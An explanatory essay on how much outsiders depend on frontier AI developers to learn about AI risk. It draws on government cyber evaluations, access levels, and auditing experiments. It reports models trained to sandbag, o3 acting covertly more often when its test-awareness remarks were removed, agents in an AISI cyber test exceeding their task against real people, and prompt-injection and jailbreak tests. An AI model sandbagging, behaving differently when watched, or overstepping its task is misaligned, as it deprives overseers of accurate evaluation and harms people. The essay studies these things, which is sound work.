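# How far the public depends on frontier AI developers for knowledge of AI risk

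## What the claim of dependence says and how to test it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and publish some of what they find. Government bodies, university researchers and independent testing organisations study the same models from outside. How much these outsiders can learn on their own matters for policy, because people who argue that developers owe the public special candour often assume that nobody else can find out how dangerous the models are. That assumption is a claim of dependence, meaning a claim that outsiders cannot answer a question about a risk, or cannot answer it in time or with confidence, unless the developer cooperates.

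### One question asked of four models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the British government's science and technology department, has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. One of its tests measures whether a model can break into and take over a simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, without human help. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps from the first foothold to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

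Outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission, because anyone may download and run its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives results for two such models. GLM-5.2 got as far into the network as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far and refused some of AISI's shorter exercises, though the testers got past the refusals by asking again. A long run on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Any group able to build such a test could repeat the work, and the developers could not stop it.

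Customers can use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, only through servers run by OpenAI or its partners, and with system-level safeguards, the filters and classifiers that block dangerous requests. AISI had better access and could test the model with its cyber safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models, tested without those safeguards, solved it in every completed run. AISI warns that this does not show how they perform in public deployment, where the safeguards are on. Conversely, a customer who tried the same test would mostly learn about the filters.

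Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to critical industry partners, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, a secondhand account. AISI could test the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete takeover of The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. Researchers without an invitation could not query the model. They could trust Anthropic or AISI, or wait for a similar model to become generally available. In the same month, AISI saw another of its largest jumps, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a rival's product offered some indirect evidence.

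Outsiders are worst placed to learn about internal models, which a company uses itself but does not release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in mathematics and would stay unreleased for months. The public knew about that model, but if a company does not disclose that a model exists, outsiders do not know there is anything to ask about.

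### What an outsider may lack

"Dependence" here covers several different shortages. Sometimes evidence is missing because only the developer can produce it. For example, only the developer can record what an internal model did on the company's machines, and if the company kept no log, there is nothing to disclose.

More often, the company already has the evidence or a competent tester could produce it within weeks, but outsiders lack access. Testing GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards is an example. AISI had the skill to run the test, and others might too, but they would need OpenAI's agreement.

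An outsider may also have the developer's answer but no way to check it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Readers of a published score then have to take the company's word for it.

An outsider may also lack early notice. On AISI's cyber tests, the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Someone who studied only open models would learn roughly what the frontier could do, but up to seven months late. That delay is acceptable for a historian but too long for a hospital deciding how fast to patch its servers. The past lag is also an unreliable guide to the future, since AISI does not claim that open models will repeat the jumps of April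 2026 on the same schedule.

Lack of money or expertise is a separate problem that developers' cooperation would not solve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of solving Zero Energy at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which many research groups could pay. But most universities could not build such a network, even if OpenAI published everything it knows. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and AISI had help from a specialist security company and the National Cyber Security Centre.

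AISI has also had to pause some testing because of a problem with one of its own tests, and more openness from developers would not have shortened the pause. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a cyber test had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it was ready to resume most testing only around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

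A rough way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the question would still go unanswered if the developer handed over everything it has. If it would, the outsider has a real problem, but not one of dependence on the developer.

### Levels of access and groups of outsiders

Access comes in degrees. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took three of the terms below from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for access to everything that surrounds a model.

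| Access | What the outsider gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read outputs | Standard test sets, hand-made attempts to get past safeguards |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Attacks that use this information as a guide |
| White-box | The weights and internal computations, and the ability to train the model further | Study of internal mechanisms, retraining that brings out dormant abilities |
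| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, deployment details, findings from internal tests | Tracing a fault to the data or method, judging how the company manages risk |

Outside-the-box access is a different kind of access from white-box access, not just a higher level of it. A researcher may have all the weights of an open model and know almost nothing about the data used to train it. A tester who can only exchange text with a model has black-box access whether its safeguard filters are on or off, but the results can be very different because the tester cannot examine the filters separately from the model.

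The level of access depends a good deal on who is asking. Government institutes that test AI models, chiefly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), often get access to closed models before launch. They also test open models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Moonshot AI model that was due to become downloadable within days of its release. The institutes found that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on preliminary cyber tests.

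Academic researchers have historically done most of their evaluation work on models whose weights, data and methods were open. Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are organisations outside both the developer and the state that test models or review a developer's safety claims. They often work under confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that these evaluators rely on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access. A few collaborations with government institutes included access to internal documents or the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

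### Who makes the claim, and what it supports

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of dependence. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and six anonymous, published this open letter on 4 June 2024. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how adequate their protections are, and how likely various harms are. They wrote that companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they did not trust all of the companies to share it voluntarily. They argued that employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that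 confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. One signatory, Saunders (2024), presented the same passage to the US Senate that September.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view from a policy perspective in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind. They describe an "inherent information deficit between industry and government" and point out that aviation regulators may inspect new aircraft and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. Without comparable information about frontier AI, they argue, policymakers and independent experts cannot assess the risks for themselves. They propose a reporting system in which developers would tell governments about current and upcoming training runs. Developers would also share evidence of risks, harms and safeguards with governments, other participating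 developers and independent experts.

The strongest version of the claim is that no outsider, however skilled and well funded, can reliably answer the most serious questions about a frontier model in time to act unless the developer cooperates. The right-to-warn letter does not quite go that far. Its signatories were well placed to know what information companies hold, but less well placed to know what a determined outsider could work out, which the letter does not address. Kolt and colleagues come closer by saying outright that others will be unable to judge, but they assert this more than they test it.

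In philosophy, *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a layperson who is rational to defer to an expert despite being unable to carry out the expert's inquiry or assess the expert's reasons. That layperson can ask other experts, as a patient asks around about cardiologists. The public may have no other experts to ask about a developer's internal model, because everyone who has seen the evidence works for that developer.

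The claim that the public depends on frontier developers for knowledge of AI risk is a premise in arguments that those developers owe the public special candour. The other premise is that people who know of a danger owe those it threatens more candour than a seller ordinarily owes a buyer, if those threatened must rely on them for that knowledge. Whether the public must rely on developers in this way is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from one risk to another. Where the public does not have to rely on them, a duty to disclose would need some other ground, for instance that the developer created the danger.

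### Two reasons for doubt

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that people look for danger in the model when it depends largely on how the model's output is used. A phishing email is malicious because of the web page it links to, which the model that wrote the text has no access to. Likewise, they argue, a would-be bioterrorist's hard problems are getting materials and growing cultures, which happen outside any chatbot. If they are right, much of the relevant knowledge lies with email providers, security teams, and the businesses that use models, and a developer could disclose all it knows about a model and still leave the important questions open.

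This argument is good for phishing but weaker for the network attack, where the model does the whole job once someone gives it a goal and a connection. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this, since they want outside testers to give early warning if AI ever automates a complex attack chain, which is close to what AISI now does. O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), grants them several points but holds that some safety measures do belong at the level of the model. Context still matters a lot even for the network attack. Zero Energy had no human defenders and no cloud services, so whether GPT-6 Astra could break into a particular bank depends on facts about the bank that OpenAI doesn't have. Narayanan and Kapoor also help the other side by conceding that there is no reliable evidence on how well companies catch misuse of their closed models, because developers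 are not transparent about it.

The other reason to doubt the claim of dependence is that developers often don't know the risks themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think this ignorance can even suit developers, because a company that builds the best possible hacking test may find a danger it cannot fix, and would then have to release the model knowing about it. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and CAISI tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then addressed.

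The public can depend on a developer for knowledge of a model's risks even if the developer lacks that knowledge itself. Whether a developer knows what its model can do is a separate question from whether only the developer could find out. The developer of GLM-5.2 may know exactly how well the model attacks networks, but anyone who downloads it can find out too. Another company may have no idea what its newest internal model can do, and while it declines to test the model, nobody else can test it either. The public then depends completely on that company. Disclosure would not help much, because the company has not yet learned what the public needs to know. It must first test the model or let others test it.

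### A measure of dependence

Dependence is therefore better measured by what outsiders could learn without the developer than by what the developer knows. For each question about risk, the test is whether a competent outsider, one with the money and skill the work requires, could answer it without the developer, and how much later and with how much more error than if the developer had cooperated.

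An outsider can start testing GLM-5.2 on the network attack the day its weights appear, and the error need not be much larger than the developer's own. AISI thinks its figures for open models are slightly low because it did not tune its methods to them. A customer of GPT-6 Astra can also start at once, but the safeguards may hide most of the model's ability, so a failed attack is weak evidence of what it could do without them. In April 2026, a researcher who had not been invited to test Mythos Preview had to infer the answer from other companies' models and hope they were similar enough. This was possible within weeks if a close rival was on sale, and perhaps after half a year if the researcher needed an open model. Outsiders have no answer for an unannounced internal model, and there is no date by which they are sure to get one.

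## Experiments that vary what an auditor may see

Researchers can measure how much limited access hinders an outside auditor. They take a model whose faults they already know, give auditors different levels of access to it, and check how often the auditors get the right answer. Several groups have run such experiments, which together test the 2024 argument by Casper and colleagues that nobody can audit a model rigorously with black-box access alone.

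### The argument against black-box audits

Their main reason is that a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors must guess which ones matter. Sensible guesses tend to miss faults that appear only on odd inputs, such as a backdoor, which is a behaviour that shows up only when the input contains a particular cue. An auditor who finds no faults has therefore proved very little, because an untried input might still trigger one.

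Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. An auditor might worry that a model answers differently when users reveal that they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for slanted answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal computations differ between the two kinds of user. If no classifier can use those computations to distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that the model treats them alike than any number of unslanted answers.

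Black-box results can also mislead. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model why it gave an answer doesn't help much, since its explanation often doesn't match what produced the answer. Auditors who cannot train a model further may also miss abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Other researchers had already shown that training on a small number of harmful examples could undo such safety measures almost entirely.

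These are good reasons, but Casper and colleagues drew them from a survey of earlier work and ran no comparison. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from better access. They concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that the tools for reading a model's internals are imperfect. Some of their evidence favours outsiders, since several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on open-weight models before trying them on the closed ones. The survey also doesn't establish how much worse an audit gets when the auditor loses access, or whether more time and money could compensate.

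### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team builds a fault into a model, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model with a hidden objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to API access, the remote connection that ordinary customers use, did not.

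This is what one would expect from the 2024 argument. If an objective affects a model's behaviour only where nobody thinks to look, more conversations may never reveal it, but the training data can contain traces of its origin. However, the successful team had two things that the other team lacked, and the comparison does not show which of them explains its success. This matters for how far the public depends on developers, because a developer may release an open model without its training data.

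*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the auditors' job harder by including models that were not hiding any abilities, so a team that suspected every model would lose. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. Sandbagging means that a model hides its abilities during a test. Developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a sandbagging model could be released to the public with too few.

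A red team of three or four people prepared ten models, five for a trial game and five for the final. Broadly, it trained two models in each set to sandbag, meaning to perform below their true ability unless a certain cue was present. For the final, it also trained the sandbaggers to make the kinds of mistakes that a weaker model makes. It gave some models, both sandbaggers and others, odd but harmless habits as false clues, such as overusing double negatives. A single auditing team of similar size then had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any other model was.

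In the trial game, the auditors had 40 person-hours and used only transcripts and prompts. They identified one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. So black-box methods did fairly well against simple concealment.

In the first phase of the final, the auditors had 160 person-hours and the models' weights, but could not train the models. They relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and judged one model in five correctly. They wrote in their report that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging. They were 95% sure that another model, Yew, was sandbagging, but it was a copy of the harmless reference model they had been using for comparison, padded by the red team to look bigger.

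The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on one correct worked answer from a test and looked for a jump in its score on that test. Cedar's scores jumped, and the auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. They also cleared one innocent model. But they dropped their first-phase suspicion of Oak, the other sandbagger, because they ran out of time before training it on the only test where it was underperforming. They classified two of the five models correctly, which the researchers describe as worse than chance. When the researchers did the missing training afterwards, Oak's score on that test rose by about 35 percentage points.

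The auditors had the weights from the start, so the two phases did not compare black-box with white-box access. One of their white-box tools was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which they had trained to recognise dishonesty. It correctly gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests. But the planted double negatives also set probes off, and the auditors had no clean way to correct for these false alarms. They did not trust the probe enough to act on it, and they recommended Cedar for release.

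Training was the most useful form of access. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, in one case by ten points on a set of hard science questions, so a higher score does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This ambiguity is acceptable to someone assessing how dangerous a model could be, because they need to know its full ability, not whether it was sandbagging.

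Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one auditing team cannot yield reliable error rates. Both sandbaggers in the final came from the same open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. Concealment that researchers train into a model may be easier to undo than concealment that arises from a model's own goals. The rules also stopped the red team from training models specifically to fool probes, which earlier work suggests is possible and which a malicious developer would be free to do. On the other hand, the models never had to reason about sandbagging, which removed a clue that auditors might otherwise have found in the chain of thought.

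### What extra queries can make up for

An auditing game with one team cannot show how that team would have done with less access and a bigger budget. Goyal and colleagues used probes instead of human auditors, which let them try many combinations of resources and run each one 64 times.

They varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries (inputs and responses) it could use, and the amount of compute. For each combination, they trained a probe to do the audit and scored it on cases it had not seen. The size of the probe was their measure of compute. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's final output. Higher levels added the numerical scores or probabilities behind that output, and then the model's internal layers, starting from the one nearest the output.

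P(a, q, c) is the best score obtained with access a, q queries and compute c. A level curve joins all the combinations with the same P. If a level curve runs from high access and few queries to low access and many queries, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries. If the curves run parallel to the query axis, extra queries do not raise the score. P is a lower bound on the best possible score, since a better method might score higher with the same resources.

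Access to a model's internals helped least when the task was to measure bias. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers that gave yes-or-no predictions about members of two groups. The fairness gap is the absolute difference between the average predictions for the two groups, so it lies between 0 and 1. With reasonably large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, while looking inside the classifiers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them can calculate it.

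The results were different for catching a dishonest developer, who may secretly report the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor asked about. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random false report as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 1,500 small classifiers, a probe given only the yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.50, even with 1,400 queries per model, because a "yes" or "no" alone doesn't show which input produced it.

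The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, compared with 0.06 for the internal layer nearest the output and 0.05 for the one nearest the input. That still comes to only about 0.69 across all settings, and going beyond about 100 queries helped little. The result also depends on how careful the cheat is. The researchers made the false reports hard to spot by matching the model's level of confidence. When they chose the substitute input by a simpler method, the raw score alone exposed the cheat almost every time.

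The last task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (sizes in billions of parameters). In the training examples, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and an instruction that the probe does not see tells the model to answer honestly or to deceive. On average, the first internal layer added 0.13 to the score, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

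Whether more queries could replace access to a model's internal layers depended on the model. The table compares two auditors who both use the largest probe. The first has 3,000 transcripts, with the replies and their word probabilities, but sees no internal layers. The second has only 100 transcripts but can also see one internal layer.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 100 transcripts, one internal layer |
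|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 |

On Gemma, an auditor to whom the developer refuses inside access can do about as well as one who has it by collecting thirty times as many transcripts. On Qwen, the auditor without access scores 0.884 with 3,000 transcripts, well short of the 0.983 that the other reaches with 100, and the last 1,200 transcripts added only 0.018. More varied questions might have helped, since by then the new transcripts were repeating statements that the probe had already seen. But the gap is large, and nothing in the results suggests that more transcripts of the same kind would close it.

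Recording the internal activity of all four models on these transcripts took 2.4 GPU-hours, or a few hours on one high-end chip, so cost was not much of an obstacle. The researchers could do this because the models' weights were open. An outsider would need the developer's agreement to get the same data from a closed model, however much they were willing to pay.

The lie detectors were much worse at lies of an unfamiliar kind. With full access and all the transcripts, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. On one kind, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More transcripts often made this worse, possibly because the detectors became too specialised. The auditors in AISI's game had a similar problem with probes they trained on true-or-false statements from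 the same collection, which picked out Cedar but failed on Oak. So white-box access looks very good when the auditor knows in advance what kind of lie to expect, but a real auditor usually won't know this.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. But a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness increasingly undermines black-box testing, especially for testing whether a model would deceive people or escape their control. From the outside, a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test looks the same as one that always behaves well.

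Sometimes the recognition is visible in the chain of thought, where the model writes that it is probably being tested. To see whether the recognition affects behaviour, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed its remarks about testing, the share of cases in which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the share from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required rewriting the model's reasoning as it worked, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

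Reading the chain of thought may not be enough either. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity 6.5% of the time, and spoken awareness, which a reader of the reasoning would catch, only 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

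Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to the raw chain of thought, the model's internal activity and versions with fewer safeguards, as well as permission to train the model further. It also says they should be able to suppress evaluation awareness wherever the developer can do so in its own tests. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, because it tests models for the leading developers before release and would be among the first to receive such access. The figures also come from the developers or from work done with them. Outsiders know how far their own tests of these models may mislead them largely because OpenAI and Anthropic helped investigate this and published the results.

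The interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but parts of the argument go further than the evidence. Apollo Research says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result. In its own experiment, when o3's remarks about testing were left in, the model still acted covertly in 13.2% of cases. The test understated the rate by nearly half, which would be serious for anyone relying on the exact figure, but it still detected the covert behaviour. Apollo also expects internal activity to be harder to disguise through training than outputs are. AISI's game gives reason for caution about this, because the red team confused the probes just by training models to overuse double negatives and repeat the options in multiple-choice questions.

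### Which questions need the developer

In the auditing games and in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they had built the fault in or told the model to misbehave. They needed to know it to score the auditors, but faults that arise by accident may be easier or harder to find. The bias and cheating experiments used tiny classifiers that took five numbers as input, while AISI's game and the lie-detection experiment used open-weight language models. There were too few games to estimate how often auditors succeed. Goyal and colleagues repeated their audits many times, but on the same four language models, so their figures are precise for those models but weak evidence about others. None of these studies separately measured how much a developer's logs and internal documents help auditors.

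Still, the results agree well enough to sort the main kinds of question by the access they require. Outsiders need only money and queries to learn how a released model behaves on average, such as how often it refuses a request or whether it treats two groups differently. They can also show that a fault exists this way, since one confirmed example is enough. Their results describe the product as sold, with its filters on, which is the right thing to measure for many purposes.

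Queries alone cannot show that a fault is absent, or that a low score on a dangerous-ability test is the best the model can do. Transcripts may reveal simple sandbagging, as they partly did in AISI's trial game. The best method tried so far against careful concealment is to train the model and see what it can do. Anyone with enough computing power can do this with an open-weight model, but outsiders need the developer's permission to do it with a closed one. The developer need not hand over the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their methods remotely on the developer's servers or work at its premises.

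Outsiders depend even more on the developer when they check answers that the developer itself supplied. If a company tests an internal model itself and shares only the outputs, careful cheating can go undetected no matter how many outputs it shares. Outsiders also need the developer's cooperation to find out whether a closed model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test, and even full access may not be enough to tell.

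Lie detection falls in between. An outsider can make up for not having access to a model's internals by collecting more transcripts if the model is like Gemma, but not if it is like Qwen. Goyal and colleagues could discover this difference only because they had the internals of both. An outsider studying a closed model has to guess which of the two it resembles, and only the developer could check.

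## Tests on released models that need no permission

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US institute CAISI downloaded them, ran the model on cloud servers it controlled, and dated its findings 8 July. Its method required nothing from Z.ai beyond what the company had already published. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is therefore a good guide to how much outsiders can learn about an open model on their own. It also covers several closed American models, which CAISI could not have tested in the same way without their developers' help.

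### GLM-5.2 from download to verdict

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, instead of using Z.ai's paid service. It ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers, and it used the settings that Z.ai recommends. A badly configured model can look weaker than it is, so CAISI checked its setup by repeating two tests for which Z.ai had reported scores, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics. It reproduced the results.

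CAISI also used a prompt that Z.ai wrote for formatting the model's answers to mathematics problems. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. So outsiders rely on a developer's instructions even when they don't need its permission, and a company that released weights with poor documentation could lead them to underrate its model.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with its own test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6, but agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding at the time.

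CAISI keeps PortBench's questions private, so no developer can train a model on them, but nobody else can check CAISI's figures either. A sceptic who doesn't trust a US government body's assessment of a Chinese competitor can at least download GLM-5.2 and write another test.

Z.ai had published no results on cyberattacks. CAISI filled this gap using ExploitBench, a public test built around 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from causing a crash to running the attacker's code. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

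Z.ai had not reported on hijacking either. CAISI had GLM-5.2 work as an assistant with access to emails, calendar events and documents, and planted malicious instructions in them. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. These results were mostly favorable to Z.ai, but the public learned of them from CAISI.

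The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't mention a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These figures are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone with the weights can remove its refusals. CAISI did not test a version with its refusals removed.

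CAISI could run the closed models only through the companies' cloud services. It used the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for the safeguard tests, but for the ability tests it ran both models, and Mythos Preview, without their system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. A university could therefore repeat GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench but not the closed models' scores. If it tried with ordinary accounts, refusals would probably lower the closed models' scores and make the open model look closer to the frontier than it is.

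### A developer's figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Both comparisons can be accurate, because they use different tests. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects and chose them before it saw any results. V4 Pro did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, and both scored 96% on one set of problems. On PortBench, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Someone who read only DeepSeek's report would have seen just the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected.

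To get from test scores to months, CAISI borrows a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores and puts the abilities on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro came out at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. The lag in months comes from finding when American models reached the level that the Chinese model has now.

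The method combines a model's abilities into one number. This is useful for tracking a race between countries but less useful for judging danger, because a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. CAISI's separate estimate of GLM-5.2's cyber ability is more useful to someone worried about attacks.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were out

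The Chinese company Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves until then. But CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities on 23 July.

UK AISI and CAISI do not mention any help from Moonshot in testing K3 or say how they got access. K3 was already on sale, so they may have tested it as customers. They report that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selective set of tests. They based their overall estimate of K3's cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, and that estimate has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

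Even so, they learned a good deal in a week. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, but it did not get as far as running an attacker's code in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models did so in an average of 20 tasks. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

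Moonshot then released the weights and a technical report, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. After that, anyone with enough computing power could run the fuller tests that the institutes had been unable to do, including retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities.

### How late the answer comes

Outsiders who want to learn about a closed model's abilities can study an open model instead, but comparable open models come out later. The table gives the delay as measured by several tests. Each row matches an open model with an earlier closed model that did about as well.

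| Open model | What the testers measured | Closed model it matched | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5, August 2025 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber ability (CAISI), short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
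| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

AISI and CAISI used different tests but agree about GLM-5.2's cyber ability. The longer delay on the network attack may reflect trouble sustaining a long plan more than a lack of hacking skill. AISI cannot tell which explanation is right from where the model stalled, and it treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

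Testing takes time too. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent body, published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, 31 days after the weights came out. CAISI took 36 days to publish its evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025. So an outsider relying on public information who wondered in February 2026 what Opus 4.6 could do in cyberattacks would have had to wait until mid-July for a decent indirect answer. The developer has a further head start because it uses a model internally before releasing it.

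In August 2026, four months after Mythos Preview, Z.ai nearly matched it with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because it thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In a later test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. On that test, an open model of similar ability was available less than five months after Mythos Preview. NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

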